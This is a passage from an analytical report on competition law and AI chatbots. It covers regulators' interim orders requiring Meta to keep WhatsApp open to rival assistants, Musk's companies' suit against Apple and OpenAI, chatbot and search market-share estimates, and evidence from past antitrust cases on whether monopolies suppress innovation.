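Three authorities have issued temporary orders against Meta to prevent harm while they investigate. Italy issued the first on 24 December 2025. In its press release *A576* (2025), the Italian Competition Authority said Meta's ban "appears to constitute an abuse" because it may limit output, market access or technical development in chatbots. The authority estimated Meta's share of European messaging apps at 60% to 70%, counting WhatsApp and Messenger together. Meta's dominance is therefore in messaging. It was a challenger in chatbots, and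 it told the authority that use of its assistant on WhatsApp in Italy was falling.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, followed on 12 January after a complaint from the makers of two assistants, Luzia and Zapia. It found strong indications of abuse and ordered Meta to suspend the terms, according to the law firm TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*.

The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, at first leaving Italy to the Italian authority. In April it also objected to the fee and extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October, including free replies. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the order let OpenAI and other very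 large companies use a paid product for free.

The Commission's findings are all "at first sight", the standard for a temporary order. In its press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission calls the ban a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for others and already opened to them. It warns of harm at a key moment, when small companies can still challenge large ones. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera says the Commission acted quickly because the market could tip to one company before the investigation ends. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019. In its full decision, it also rejected Meta's arguments about technical load and other routes to users, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants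 published by EU Commission*.

The order against Meta leaves open how much the chatbots needed WhatsApp, because the legal test did not require the Commission to show that they depended on it. Under a 1998 European ruling, a dominant company that refused to share its infrastructure broke the law only if, among other things, rivals could not do without it. In 2025 the EU's highest court dropped that condition for platforms built for outsiders to use. Schrepel finds that the WhatsApp decision is the first in which the Commission has applied the newer rule, stating that "access does not need to be indispensable". The Commission could therefore rule against Meta even if every excluded chatbot had another good way to reach people. The lenient test in the American *Microsoft* case left a similar question open, though both tests may be sensible ways to protect competition.

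In *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the law firm Steptoe expects the final decision in the main case to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable" after all, and on whether losing it eliminates effective competition. The firm also notes that a court suspended a temporary order of this kind in 2001 because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm could be repaired.

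### Lost users and lost products

The ban removed one way of using ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, but people could still open them in a browser or an app. Their developers lost users, some of whom lost the only chatbot they had tried. Nobody has shown that any of the three companies cancelled a feature or slowed its research as a result.

Poke comes closer to being a lost product. Interaction designed it to work inside messaging apps, where it reads a short message, consults the user's email and calendar, and then rearranges a meeting or books a trip. The company told the Italian authority that a separate app "is not an alternative", because it would lose much of what makes Poke useful. Working inside a messaging app is part of the invention, so closing WhatsApp to Poke took away the European version of the product as well as a convenient way to reach users. But Poke also worked over Apple's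 iMessage and ordinary text messages, and Interaction was only starting up in Europe. The company predicted that exclusion would wipe it out there, but it had an interest in the outcome of the case.

Both start-ups also said that the ban would make it harder to raise money. That would suppress investment in an AI product, which the search case never quite showed. But the published passages include no investor's letter or abandoned funding round, although four months would be a short time for one to appear. Elcano added that users who moved could not take their past conversations with them, so Luzia would become less helpful to them. This loss of quality is at least specific, but it too is Elcano's prediction, and nobody has measured it.

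The rule for newcomers may have done more harm than the rule for existing services. A developer who planned a WhatsApp assistant in November 2025 could not launch it, and would probably have dropped the idea without telling a regulator. No such developer appears in the published evidence. The authorities could look for them among companies that withdrew an application for API access or had one rejected by Meta.

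The remedy could also discourage other companies from opening their platforms. The Commission held that Meta could no longer argue that sharing would weaken its incentive to invest, because it "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access". That is reasonable for an interface Meta has already built. But the next company that considers opening its platform will know that it may be unable to close it again, or even charge for access, for years, and some will keep theirs closed. One case can't show whether that loss would be larger than the gain from a few more chatbots on WhatsApp. Schrepel also points out that the Commission has not said what fee would be lawful.

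### Musk's companies against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025, X Corp, which runs the social network X, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. Elon Musk controls both plaintiffs, and xAI has since become SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

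Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, so that its assistant, Siri, could pass questions to it but to no other chatbot. The plaintiffs said this gave OpenAI a stream of users and prompts that rivals needed in order to improve. They also accused Apple of favouring OpenAI's app over theirs in the App Store, as AppleInsider's *Elon Musk's X corp files to dismiss App Store favoritism case* (2026) describes.

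In autumn 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the suit. At that stage a court considers only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so his decision did not establish that any of them were. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*) but kept those against OpenAI.

OpenAI demanded to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims. The judge first asked for a copy to read in private (Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that the agreement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI and refused to let the company see it (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). There is no finding, even a provisional one, that Apple or OpenAI did anything wrong. The settlement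 doesn't show whether the claim was strong, because a company may settle a weak claim to save trouble or a strong one to avoid losing.

Even if the allegations were true, they would mean only that xAI had a harder time reaching users. Grok was already available in the App Store, and xAI kept releasing new versions during the suit. Only the argument about prompts could connect Apple's choice to Grok's quality. It resembles the argument about scale in the search case, which is weaker for chatbots than for search engines. Chatbot prompts may be more useful than searches, but xAI would need to show that Grok got worse, or improved more slowly, because it lacked them.

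Apple holds the records that could test the remaining claims. Its ranking data would show whether Grok ranked lower in the App Store than its downloads and reviews justified, and its internal messages would show whether it considered building in a second chatbot and what stopped it. Now that Apple is out of the case, the plaintiffs have less reason to seek these records.

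## Market data on entry, funding and shares

Most of the witnesses and companies quoted so far had something to gain from the outcome of a case. Market data are less biased, though the companies supply some of them. Google held almost 90% of US search queries, and no major rival appeared for more than a decade. Judge Mehta listed eight main chatbot companies less than three years after ChatGPT came out. Both sides of the argument about suppressed AI innovation cite this contrast between search and chatbots.

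### Google's share of search

Mehta found that Google's share of US queries rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and that it had nearly 95% on phones. In September 2025 he wrote that no existing rival had taken share from Google and no new competitor had entered.

Later figures come mostly from StatCounter, a web analytics company. Its tracking code runs on more than 1.5 million websites, according to Alphametic's *Global Search Engine Market Share in the Top 15 GDP Nations*. StatCounter's US shares were 87.45% for Google and 7.4% for Bing in VITA's *Search Engine Technology Roadmap* (2024), a planning document from Virginia's state IT agency. Search Engine Journal has since reported 84.13% for Google and 10.52% for Bing, a loss of 3.32 percentage points for Google and a gain of 3.12 for Bing.

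This shift can't safely be attributed to the lawsuit or AI, because StatCounter counts a search only when the user clicks through to a website it tracks. According to Colorlib, 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click. If AI Overviews stop more people from clicking than Bing's summaries do, Google's measured share will fall even if nobody changes search engine. StatCounter's figures are also lower than the court's. They put Google at 78.58% in 2015, when the court's measure was probably well above 80%, so the two sets of figures can't be combined to show a fall from 89% to 84%.

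### Shares of chatbot use

The remedies opinion contains two estimates of chatbot use, both by competing chatbot makers. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7%. Google estimated that on 28 March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries and the Gemini app 140 million. Google also estimated over 200 million for Meta AI and 155 million for three smaller chatbots combined, which gives ChatGPT about 71% of the total.

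Three research firms have published figures on chatbot use for 2026. Similarweb estimates website visits, and Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) converts Similarweb's estimates into shares for seven chatbots. Sensor Tower estimates each assistant's monthly users, as reported in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Graphite estimates sessions on websites and apps combined, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

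| Who measured, and when | What they counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | US market, by its own calculation | 85% | 7% | 3% |
| Google, March 2025 | Daily queries to six chatbots | 71% | 8% | Not listed |
| Sensor Tower, May 2026 | Monthly users worldwide | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Graphite, September 2026 | Web and app sessions on six chatbots | Over 81% | – | – |
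| Similarweb, October 2026 | Web visits worldwide to seven chatbots | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Similarweb, October 2026 | US web visits to seven chatbots | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% |

Estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 therefore range from 46% to 81%. Most of the spread probably comes from what each firm counts. Someone who opens Gemini once a month and ChatGPT ten times a day counts as one user of each in Sensor Tower's figures but adds hundreds of sessions to ChatGPT's total in Graphite's. Similarweb's web figures leave out apps, so they miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones. Similarweb warns in *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* that the data do not fit a single market share. The 85% figure for 2024 and the 46% figure for 2026 measure different things, so they do not show that ChatGPT's share collapsed.

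A trend within one data series is safer to interpret. In Similarweb's data, ChatGPT's share of visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then recovered slightly. Gemini, which had only 5.6% of visits in February 2025, peaked at 28.6% the following June and had slipped to 24.7% by October 2026. ChatGPT's rivals grew mostly by adding use rather than by taking it from ChatGPT, which had almost as many visits in October 2026 (6.05 billion) as a year earlier (6.17 billion), while the total for all seven services grew by 27%.

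Chatbot users also find it easy to add a second product. Firullo (2026) presented browsing data to other researchers in *Beyond Search*. About half of the participants used chatbots, and about 40% of those chatbot users used more than one. A new chatbot can therefore gain users without persuading them to give up the one they already use.

### What chatbots have done to Google's queries

In November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer product, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI counts only questions that lead ChatGPT to search the web as search-like queries (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). Fry did not give a source for Google's volume.

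If Fry is right, ChatGPT answers 20 such questions for every 100 searches on Google. StatCounter put Google's worldwide share of search at 89.9% in September, which implies about 11 searches on all other search engines combined for every 100 on Google. Together, these figures give Google about 76% of the total and ChatGPT about 15%. This is a rough sum that mixes two kinds of data, but it suggests that a chatbot may be the new entrant that search had lacked for so long. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" in August 2026.

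Despite ChatGPT's success, its search feature probably relies heavily on the search engine Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026).

Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen the month before, for the first time in 22 years, according to Search Engine Land's *Google searches in Apple's Safari fall for first time in 22 years*. His testimony is the best-known sign that chatbots were taking searches from Google. *Judge rules Google must share some search data* (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 9% of its stock market value after he spoke, though it later recovered.

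Cue's evidence covered one month in one browser, and the reports don't give the size of the fall. Cue also wanted Google to keep paying Apple, so he had reason to stress how much competition Google already faced. Google's reply was about total queries from Apple's "devices and platforms" and didn't address Safari separately. Mehta concluded only that AI products "may be having some impact" on the use of search engines.

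He also thought AI Overviews had "potentially strengthened" Google's position, citing the rise of 1.5% to 2% in US queries since their launch. New phones or a busy news year could also add queries, so that figure alone does not show how much of the rise AI Overviews caused. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* makes the causal claim in its title, but Google had an interest in reassuring website owners and investors. Alphabet's search revenue also rose, reaching $105 billion in the first half of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier.

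Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used better data, the desktop browsing records of 45,386 US households from October 2024 to July 2025. They first compared about 1,000 households that began using ChatGPT regularly with others that began later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for a few weeks after a household started, then fell, and after 20 to 30 weeks the drop was about 39% of the earlier average. But a household that starts using ChatGPT may have just begun a new job or a course, which might have changed its searching anyway.

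The second comparison deals with that problem by using a date that no household chose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with households that had used Gemini. They found no detectable change in searches overall. Households that had searched relatively little cut their weekly searches by 3.71, or 36%, while the estimate for heavier searchers was too imprecise to be useful. A July version of the study had reported an overall fall of 9.4%, according to PPC Land, so the average effect evidently depends on how the researchers analyse the data. All the data come from desktop computers and predate the widespread use of AI Mode.

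Chatbots have therefore replaced some searches, though the total number of Google searches has probably kept growing. The contracts were in force throughout the study, so they did not prevent that replacement.

### The funding boom and the payments

Mehta cited investment in AI as one reason for not banning Google's payments for default placement. Before the AI boom, investors had reportedly treated search as a "no fly zone". He wrote that by 2025, established companies were investing and start-ups were receiving "hundreds of billions of dollars" to develop products that threatened traditional search.

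Mehta drew two conclusions from this. First, well-funded AI companies might be able to bid against Google for a place on phones, so Google's payments no longer guaranteed that it would win. Second, a court should hesitate before handicapping Google in a business where it was one competitor among many. The first conclusion is a prediction about what rivals could do from 2025 onwards, and it can be right even if the contracts had kept rivals out for the previous ten years, as Mehta believed they had in search.

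The "hundreds of billions" combines what start-ups raised with what large companies spent on their own AI, so it isn't a figure for venture capital. The dominant platforms also supplied some of the start-ups' money, more than $24 billion of it by the FTC's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, so that funding is weaker evidence that the market is open.

By late 2026 the largest start-ups were outgrowing venture capital. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI may begin selling its own early in 2027. Both are large enough to bid for default placements. OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, and in October it announced that it would show pictures of sponsored products. This bears out Mehta's expectation that chatbots would move towards the shopping queries that earn Google most of its money, but it doesn't yet show that phone makers will choose chatbots over Google.

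### Prices

Search engines are free to use, so the relevant price is what advertisers pay. Mehta found that Google had raised text ad prices without any real constraint from competitors. Its ad revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021, though most of that growth could have come from more searches and clicks rather than higher prices.

Most people use chatbots for free, but software developers pay for the models behind them by the token. Momentic reports that list prices kept falling in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, came out the same month at $0.10 and $0.50. Answering a thousand 1,000-token questions with 500-token answers would cost a developer $3.50 with Terra and 35 cents with Haiku.

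Competition for customers can lower prices, but so can better chips and more efficient models, because even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs drop far enough. The falling prices are consistent with a competitive business in 2026, but they provide little evidence about the years before ChatGPT.

### What a boom after 2022 can show

Suppose that somebody could have launched a popular chatbot at the end of 2020, but that Google's conduct delayed it until the end of 2022. These invented figures show how many million people might have used chatbots in an average month of each year:

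| Year | Launch at the end of 2020 | Launch at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 0 |
| 2022 | 150 | 0 |
| 2023 | 350 | 200 |
| 2024 | 700 | 600 |
| 2025 | 1,100 | 1,050 |
| 2026 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The later launch catches up because the models are better and cheaper by then, so people adopt them faster. In total, the public loses 500 million person-years of use to the delay. The 2026 figures don't show this loss, because both columns have the same number of users that year and could well have the same companies and prices.

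Only the right-hand column can be observed. It would look the same if nobody had suppressed anything and the technology had simply not been ready before the end of 2022. Current data on users, funding or shares therefore can't show whether the left-hand column was ever possible. If an earlier start had also sped up research, the 2026 market would be more advanced than it is, but that market can't be observed either.

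The boom rules out the strongest version of the claim. Google's contracts were in force when ChatGPT appeared and for three years afterwards, and they did not keep chatbots from reaching hundreds of millions of people. They could still have stopped an earlier chatbot. In the example above, contracts that put half of all users out of reach stop a chatbot that costs 32 to launch and would otherwise earn 60, but not one that would otherwise earn 100. ChatGPT may have been good enough to succeed without defaults, while a more modest product in 2020 would have needed them.

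OpenAI's history is evidence against the idea that Google's contracts delayed chatbots for long. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. It had no search advertising to protect and could have put a chatbot on a website at any time, but it took more than two years to do so. That suggests that something other than Google's contracts held it back, such as the lack of a good method of training a model to hold a conversation. This history is less informative about Google, which had LaMDA by 2021 and might have released it sooner if it had faced a stronger search rival.

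### Why so few companies entered search

A lack of entry does not prove that a market is closed either, because the market may be expensive to enter and already well served. Apple expected a search engine to cost it billions of dollars a year, and Microsoft had only about 6% of US queries after two decades of heavy spending.

Microsoft chooses the default search engine on most desktop computers because it makes Windows, yet Google still has roughly 82% of desktop searches worldwide and Bing just over 10%, according to Search Engine Journal. Many people evidently switch from the default to Google, which hints at the role of quality and habit. Google's share is higher still on phones, where the contracts covered far more of the defaults. But Microsoft was also late to phones, so the gap between phones and desktops doesn't measure the effect of the contracts.

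The AI boom provides a better comparison. Training a leading language model costs billions of dollars, much like building a search engine, yet investors paid for several of them. This makes the finding that investors avoided search for reasons beyond cost more believable. In 2022, search had a very good incumbent with contracts for the best positions, and chatbots did not. The comparison can't separate the effect of the incumbent's quality from that of its contracts, but it supports the claim that Google suppressed innovation in search more than the claim that nothing was suppressed.

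### Two accounts of Google's position

Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* that AI disrupted Google's core business while the court was still considering remedies. It says that "innovation and competition in online search markets do not wait for judges" and that five-year trials can't keep up with technology. The court's figures support much of this argument. Google had one of the most valuable distribution networks in the world and its own language model before ChatGPT existed, yet OpenAI estimated that Google had only 7% of the US chatbot market in December 2024. Google's share would surely have been larger if it had been able to shut out rivals in AI.

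This argument works well for the years since 2022, but the example shows why it is much weaker as a claim that the contracts did no harm before then. Reason Foundation also overstates its case when it writes that firms are no longer likely to try to close the gap in search data. OpenAI asked Google for search results in 2024 and has been building its own index since.

The second account, that dominance has carried over into AI, starts from Gemini's recovery. The app had about 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and passed a billion in August 2026 (林, 2026, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*). AI Mode separately passed a billion. Google has built Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software, so people come across it without downloading anything. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026), says that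 Google wins if people see no reason to look elsewhere for AI answers. Those who hold this view add that Google owes part of its search audience to contracts that a court has found illegal.

The argument is strongest for AI Mode and AI Overviews, which are built into the search engine. AI Mode reached a billion monthly users in well under two years, while ChatGPT took about three and a half. These counts are generous, since they include anyone who opens AI Mode once a month, but no start-up could put a new product in front of so many people so quickly.

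Distribution explains only part of the Gemini app's growth. Google already had Android, Chrome and Search when Gemini's share was 7%, and it began paying Samsung to preinstall the app in January 2025. Something else must have changed, most likely the quality of the models. Gemini's share of web visits has also fallen since June 2026, although Google still has these distribution channels. That share doesn't closely track Android use across countries. It was 20% in India, where nearly every phone runs Android, and 36% in Japan, where the iPhone is unusually popular. This comparison is limited because it excludes the app, which many Indians presumably use instead of the website.

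Even if Google has extended its dominance to AI, it has done so by releasing AI products, which is hard to call suppression. Rivals could still be discouraged if they conclude that Google will copy any good idea and show it to a billion people. Anthropic has not been discouraged so far, and visits to Claude's website grew more than sixfold in the year to October 2026. Visits to Perplexity's website fell by 60% over the same period. Perplexity answers the sort of question that people used to type into Google, so it competes with AI Mode much more directly than Claude does, which earns much of its money from businesses and programmers. But Perplexity also competes with ChatGPT's search feature, and more of its US users are on its app than on its website, so the fall in visits can't simply be attributed to Google.

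## Evidence from earlier antitrust cases and from experiments

To estimate what would have happened without a monopolist's conduct, economists look for a comparison group of firms, technologies or people that a court ruling or an experiment did not affect. Litigation records rarely contain one. The main studies with a comparison group cover telephones, server software, drugs and search engines, and none of them counts AI products. They can still show whether foreclosure and the replacement effect reduce innovation in practice, and roughly by how much.

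### Bell's patents and Bell's customers

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the US telephone network. Its Bell System included local telephone companies, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell's research, lobbied against a split. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the Bell System had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

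Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, asked whether other companies then built more on Bell's inventions. Inventors have to cite the patents they build on, so the researchers counted other companies' citations to patents Bell had published before the lawsuit. They compared these with citations to about 70,000 patents from other companies, matched by age, technology class and number of earlier citations. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose 17% relative to the matched patents, or by about 1,000 citations. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose 32%, while those from large, old companies rose only 6%.

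The gains came only from outside telecommunications, although 42% of the patents belonged to that industry. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a rival could use Bell's technology for free but had almost no one to sell to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same split between industries in the journal version of the study.

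The main weakness is the use of patent citations to measure innovation. A citation shows that an inventor drew on an older patent, but not that a product followed, and patent examiners add some of the citations.

Rivals gained access to Bell's customers only after a second lawsuit, which the Justice Department filed in 1974. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and did so two years later. These companies could then buy equipment from anyone and had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their lines. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

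*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting by US inventors in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. The two had moved together through the 1970s. After the breakup was announced, patenting in Bell's fields rose 19% relative to the other fields (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies outside Bell produced the increase, and almost two-thirds of it came from companies that already held patents. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24% compared with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, though Bell produced more of the patents that later inventors cited most.

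This study comes closer than the others to measuring suppressed innovation. If ending the exclusion raised patenting by 19%, the exclusion had been preventing 19 of every 119 patents that would otherwise have existed, or about 16%. This estimate assumes that an earlier breakup would have had the same effect, which is hard to know.

Software patents also arrived in the early 1980s, regulators loosened the rules on data services, and Congress created a new appeals court for patents. Even without software and data patents, Watzinger and Schnitzer find a 16% increase in patents. Research spending by other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4% to 6% of sales, so these companies were not just patenting more of the same work. But Watzinger and Schnitzer can't separate the effect of the breakup itself from that of the equal-access rules that came with it. They also applied their method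 to the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against rival refiners, and found a 15% rise in oil-related patents.

Their paper also recounts that Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934. AT&T's management kept it secret because it expected customers who feared being recorded to use the telephone less. As the replacement effect predicts, the monopolist withheld a new device to protect its existing revenue. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that Google withheld LaMDA for this reason.

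### More patents without more products

The *Microsoft* case ended in a 2001 settlement that restricted the company's conduct without breaking it up, so it resembles the Google search judgment more than the Bell breakup does. In *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform*, Thatchenkery and Katila (2022) studied how the case affected companies whose software ran on Microsoft's server version of Windows. They followed 66 public US companies in five markets from 1998 to 2004. Microsoft was a leading seller in databases and developer tools, with about 15% of each market, and had almost no share of the other three, which served as the comparison.

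After the settlement, companies in Microsoft's two markets applied for 4.2 more patents a year relative to the comparison companies, a large effect given that the average company in the sample applied for between five and six. Companies with small market shares accounted for the increase. These companies also seem to have become less afraid of Microsoft, since 94% of them named it as a competitor in their annual reports before the settlement and 61% did afterwards.

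Thatchenkery and Katila collected 3,684 product launches by these companies and found no increase to match the one in patents. The companies' return on sales fell by 9.1 percentage points relative to the comparison companies, and the number of private companies fell by 30% in Microsoft's markets and 20% in the others. The researchers suspect that Microsoft had been supplying useful tools and became less generous after the case. For instance, it dropped its own version of the Java programming language. Reviewers had praised that version for its speed, while the government had described it as part of a plan to kill Java on other systems. The loss of profit faded within ten years, but the increase in patents lasted.

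The study covers only five markets, so anything else that affected databases and developer tools differently from, say, security software after 2001 could be mistaken for an effect of the settlement. The dot-com crash is the most obvious possibility. The two groups had followed similar paths before the settlement, which supports the comparison but doesn't rule out a shock that arrived at the same time. A 15 per cent market share is also far from a monopoly. Microsoft's power came from Windows, and the study measures the effect of that power only indirectly.

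People often credit the *Microsoft* case with clearing the way for Google. This study can't confirm that, because it leaves out consumer software.

The settlement looks like a success if we count patents, but it seems to have changed very little if we count product launches. This difference matters for the argument about AI because the accusation against Google is about products that people could have used.

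### Buying a rival and ending its project

A monopolist can also buy a new product and stop developing it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this among more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. Drugs suit the question because outsiders can track a project's development even after it is acquired. The researchers called an acquisition overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same way.

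Projects in overlapping acquisitions were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects whose buyers had nothing similar. The difference was concentrated where the buyer faced few competitors and where its own patent was years from expiring, as the replacement effect predicts. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the FTC. From these patterns, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", or about 46 to 63 a year.

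One example is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it.

The general result depends on inferring a motive from a pattern. The researchers tested several innocent explanations, such as buyers picking up projects that were already failing, and found little support for them. But a company that already sells a similar drug may still be better at recognising a hopeless one. The effect on the public is also uncertain, because the prospect of selling to a large company encourages people to start projects. Most drug candidates fail anyway, so ending a project does not always deprive the public of a medicine.

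Politicians have already extended the drug finding to technology. The 2021 executive order on competition cites it, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Are ‘Killer Acquisitions’ by Tech Giants a Real Threat to Competition?*, and the accompanying fact sheet accuses the largest platforms of such deals. But in the best-known platform acquisition, Facebook bought Instagram and kept it going. The FTC mainly accused Facebook of keeping its monopoly by buying a competitive threat. The drug finding, by contrast, comes from projects that stopped altogether, and Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that buyers deliberately delayed the projects they continued.

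Platform acquisitions might also discourage investors from funding similar start-ups. Thatchenkery and Katila cite a 2020 paper by Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales for the broader idea that a platform selling its own applications may block other developers' chances to innovate. An effect on funding would be hard to isolate, because platforms may buy start-ups when their type of product is most fashionable, and funding might have fallen afterwards anyway. Even a clear effect would not confirm Nadella's claim that investors avoided search because of Google's position, since it would come from acquisitions rather than contracts for default placement.

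### Paying people to use Bing

An experiment can create its own comparison group. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, wanted to know why people use Google: because it is better, because they think it is better, or because it is already there. In spring 2024 they recruited US desktop users from a survey site and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, of whom 96% used Google. The researchers assigned the Google users to four groups at random:

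| What Google users got | Bing's share of their searches during the paid period | Bing's share near the end of the two months |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant offer | – | 1% |
| A question about which search engine they wanted, with help setting it | – | 2.5% |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 73% | About 40% |
| $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then the same question and help | 31%, 64% or 74% | 22% for the three offers together |

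Hardly anyone switched search engines when asked. Google has long said that competition is a click away, but the ease of switching made no difference to these users because they wanted Google. However, a third of those who were paid to try Bing for two weeks chose to keep it. Of those who kept it and answered a later survey, two-thirds said it was better than they had expected.

Of the people in the two-day group who accepted the offer, 46% were still using Bing two months later. In the survey, 38% of those who stayed said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

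So defaults work partly through inertia and partly by keeping people from finding out what the alternative is like. This partly supports both sides in the search case. Most people do prefer Google, as its lawyers said, but some of that preference comes from never having used anything else.

The result is lower than Whinston's estimate at trial that about two-thirds of queries would stay with a weaker search engine if it became the default. But his figure included phones, where changing a setting may be harder, while Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers. Their sample was also better educated than the public, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10.

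The researchers used these results to build a model of the US desktop market and test remedies. If everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both products were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. A menu for choosing a search engine would add only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points, but it would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many would be stuck with a product they disliked. The best compromise in the model, starting everyone on Bing and offering a choice later, would take 15 points from Google and leave users about as well off as before.

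Google would therefore keep about three-quarters of desktop searches even if users were perfectly informed. This fits Judge Mehta's view that quality explains much of Google's position. However, the model leaves out the extra investment that a larger Bing might attract, which matters most for whether innovation was suppressed.

### How much more data would help

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate how much its results improve as it collects more queries and clicks. For queries new to Bing, they estimated that Google's data would raise the click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their model, sharing the data barely changes market shares.

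The researchers call this part more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions. It also covers only queries and clicks. OpenAI had asked Google for search results, which depend on Google's index and ranking as well, so a small benefit from click data doesn't mean OpenAI's request was unimportant.

Another test bears on why rivals invested so little. The extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page for some of the people trying Bing. They noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. If users respond that weakly to quality, a rival has little to gain from improving, with or without Google's contracts. This weakens the argument that foreclosure explains the low investment in search, and it fits Google's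 2020 study of search quality. However, two weeks may be too short for people to act on their annoyance.

Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has consulted for Google in litigation. The researchers registered their plan for the experiment before collecting the data, which limits how much anyone could have steered the main results. The estimate from the logs is harder for outsiders to check, but it goes against Microsoft's interest, since Bing would obviously benefit from data sharing. Funding is less of a worry in the Bell and Microsoft studies, which had support from public research agencies in Germany and the United States.

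### What carries over to AI

The Bell studies give the best reason to take the accusation against Google seriously. They show that exclusion can hold back a whole field, even when the monopolist runs one of the best laboratories in the world. But the size of the effect they found doesn't apply to Google, because a telephone maker in 1970 could not reach most American homes without Bell's permission, while a company that made a chatbot in 2021 could put it on a website.

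ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) applies the Bell result to today's platforms but warns that a breakup has "potentially enormous costs". The 19% figure comes from a breakup, which Mehta did not order. He banned exclusivity, so his judgment is stronger than the 1956 decree on access to customers, which mattered most. It is weaker than the 1982 settlement because Google can still pay for defaults.

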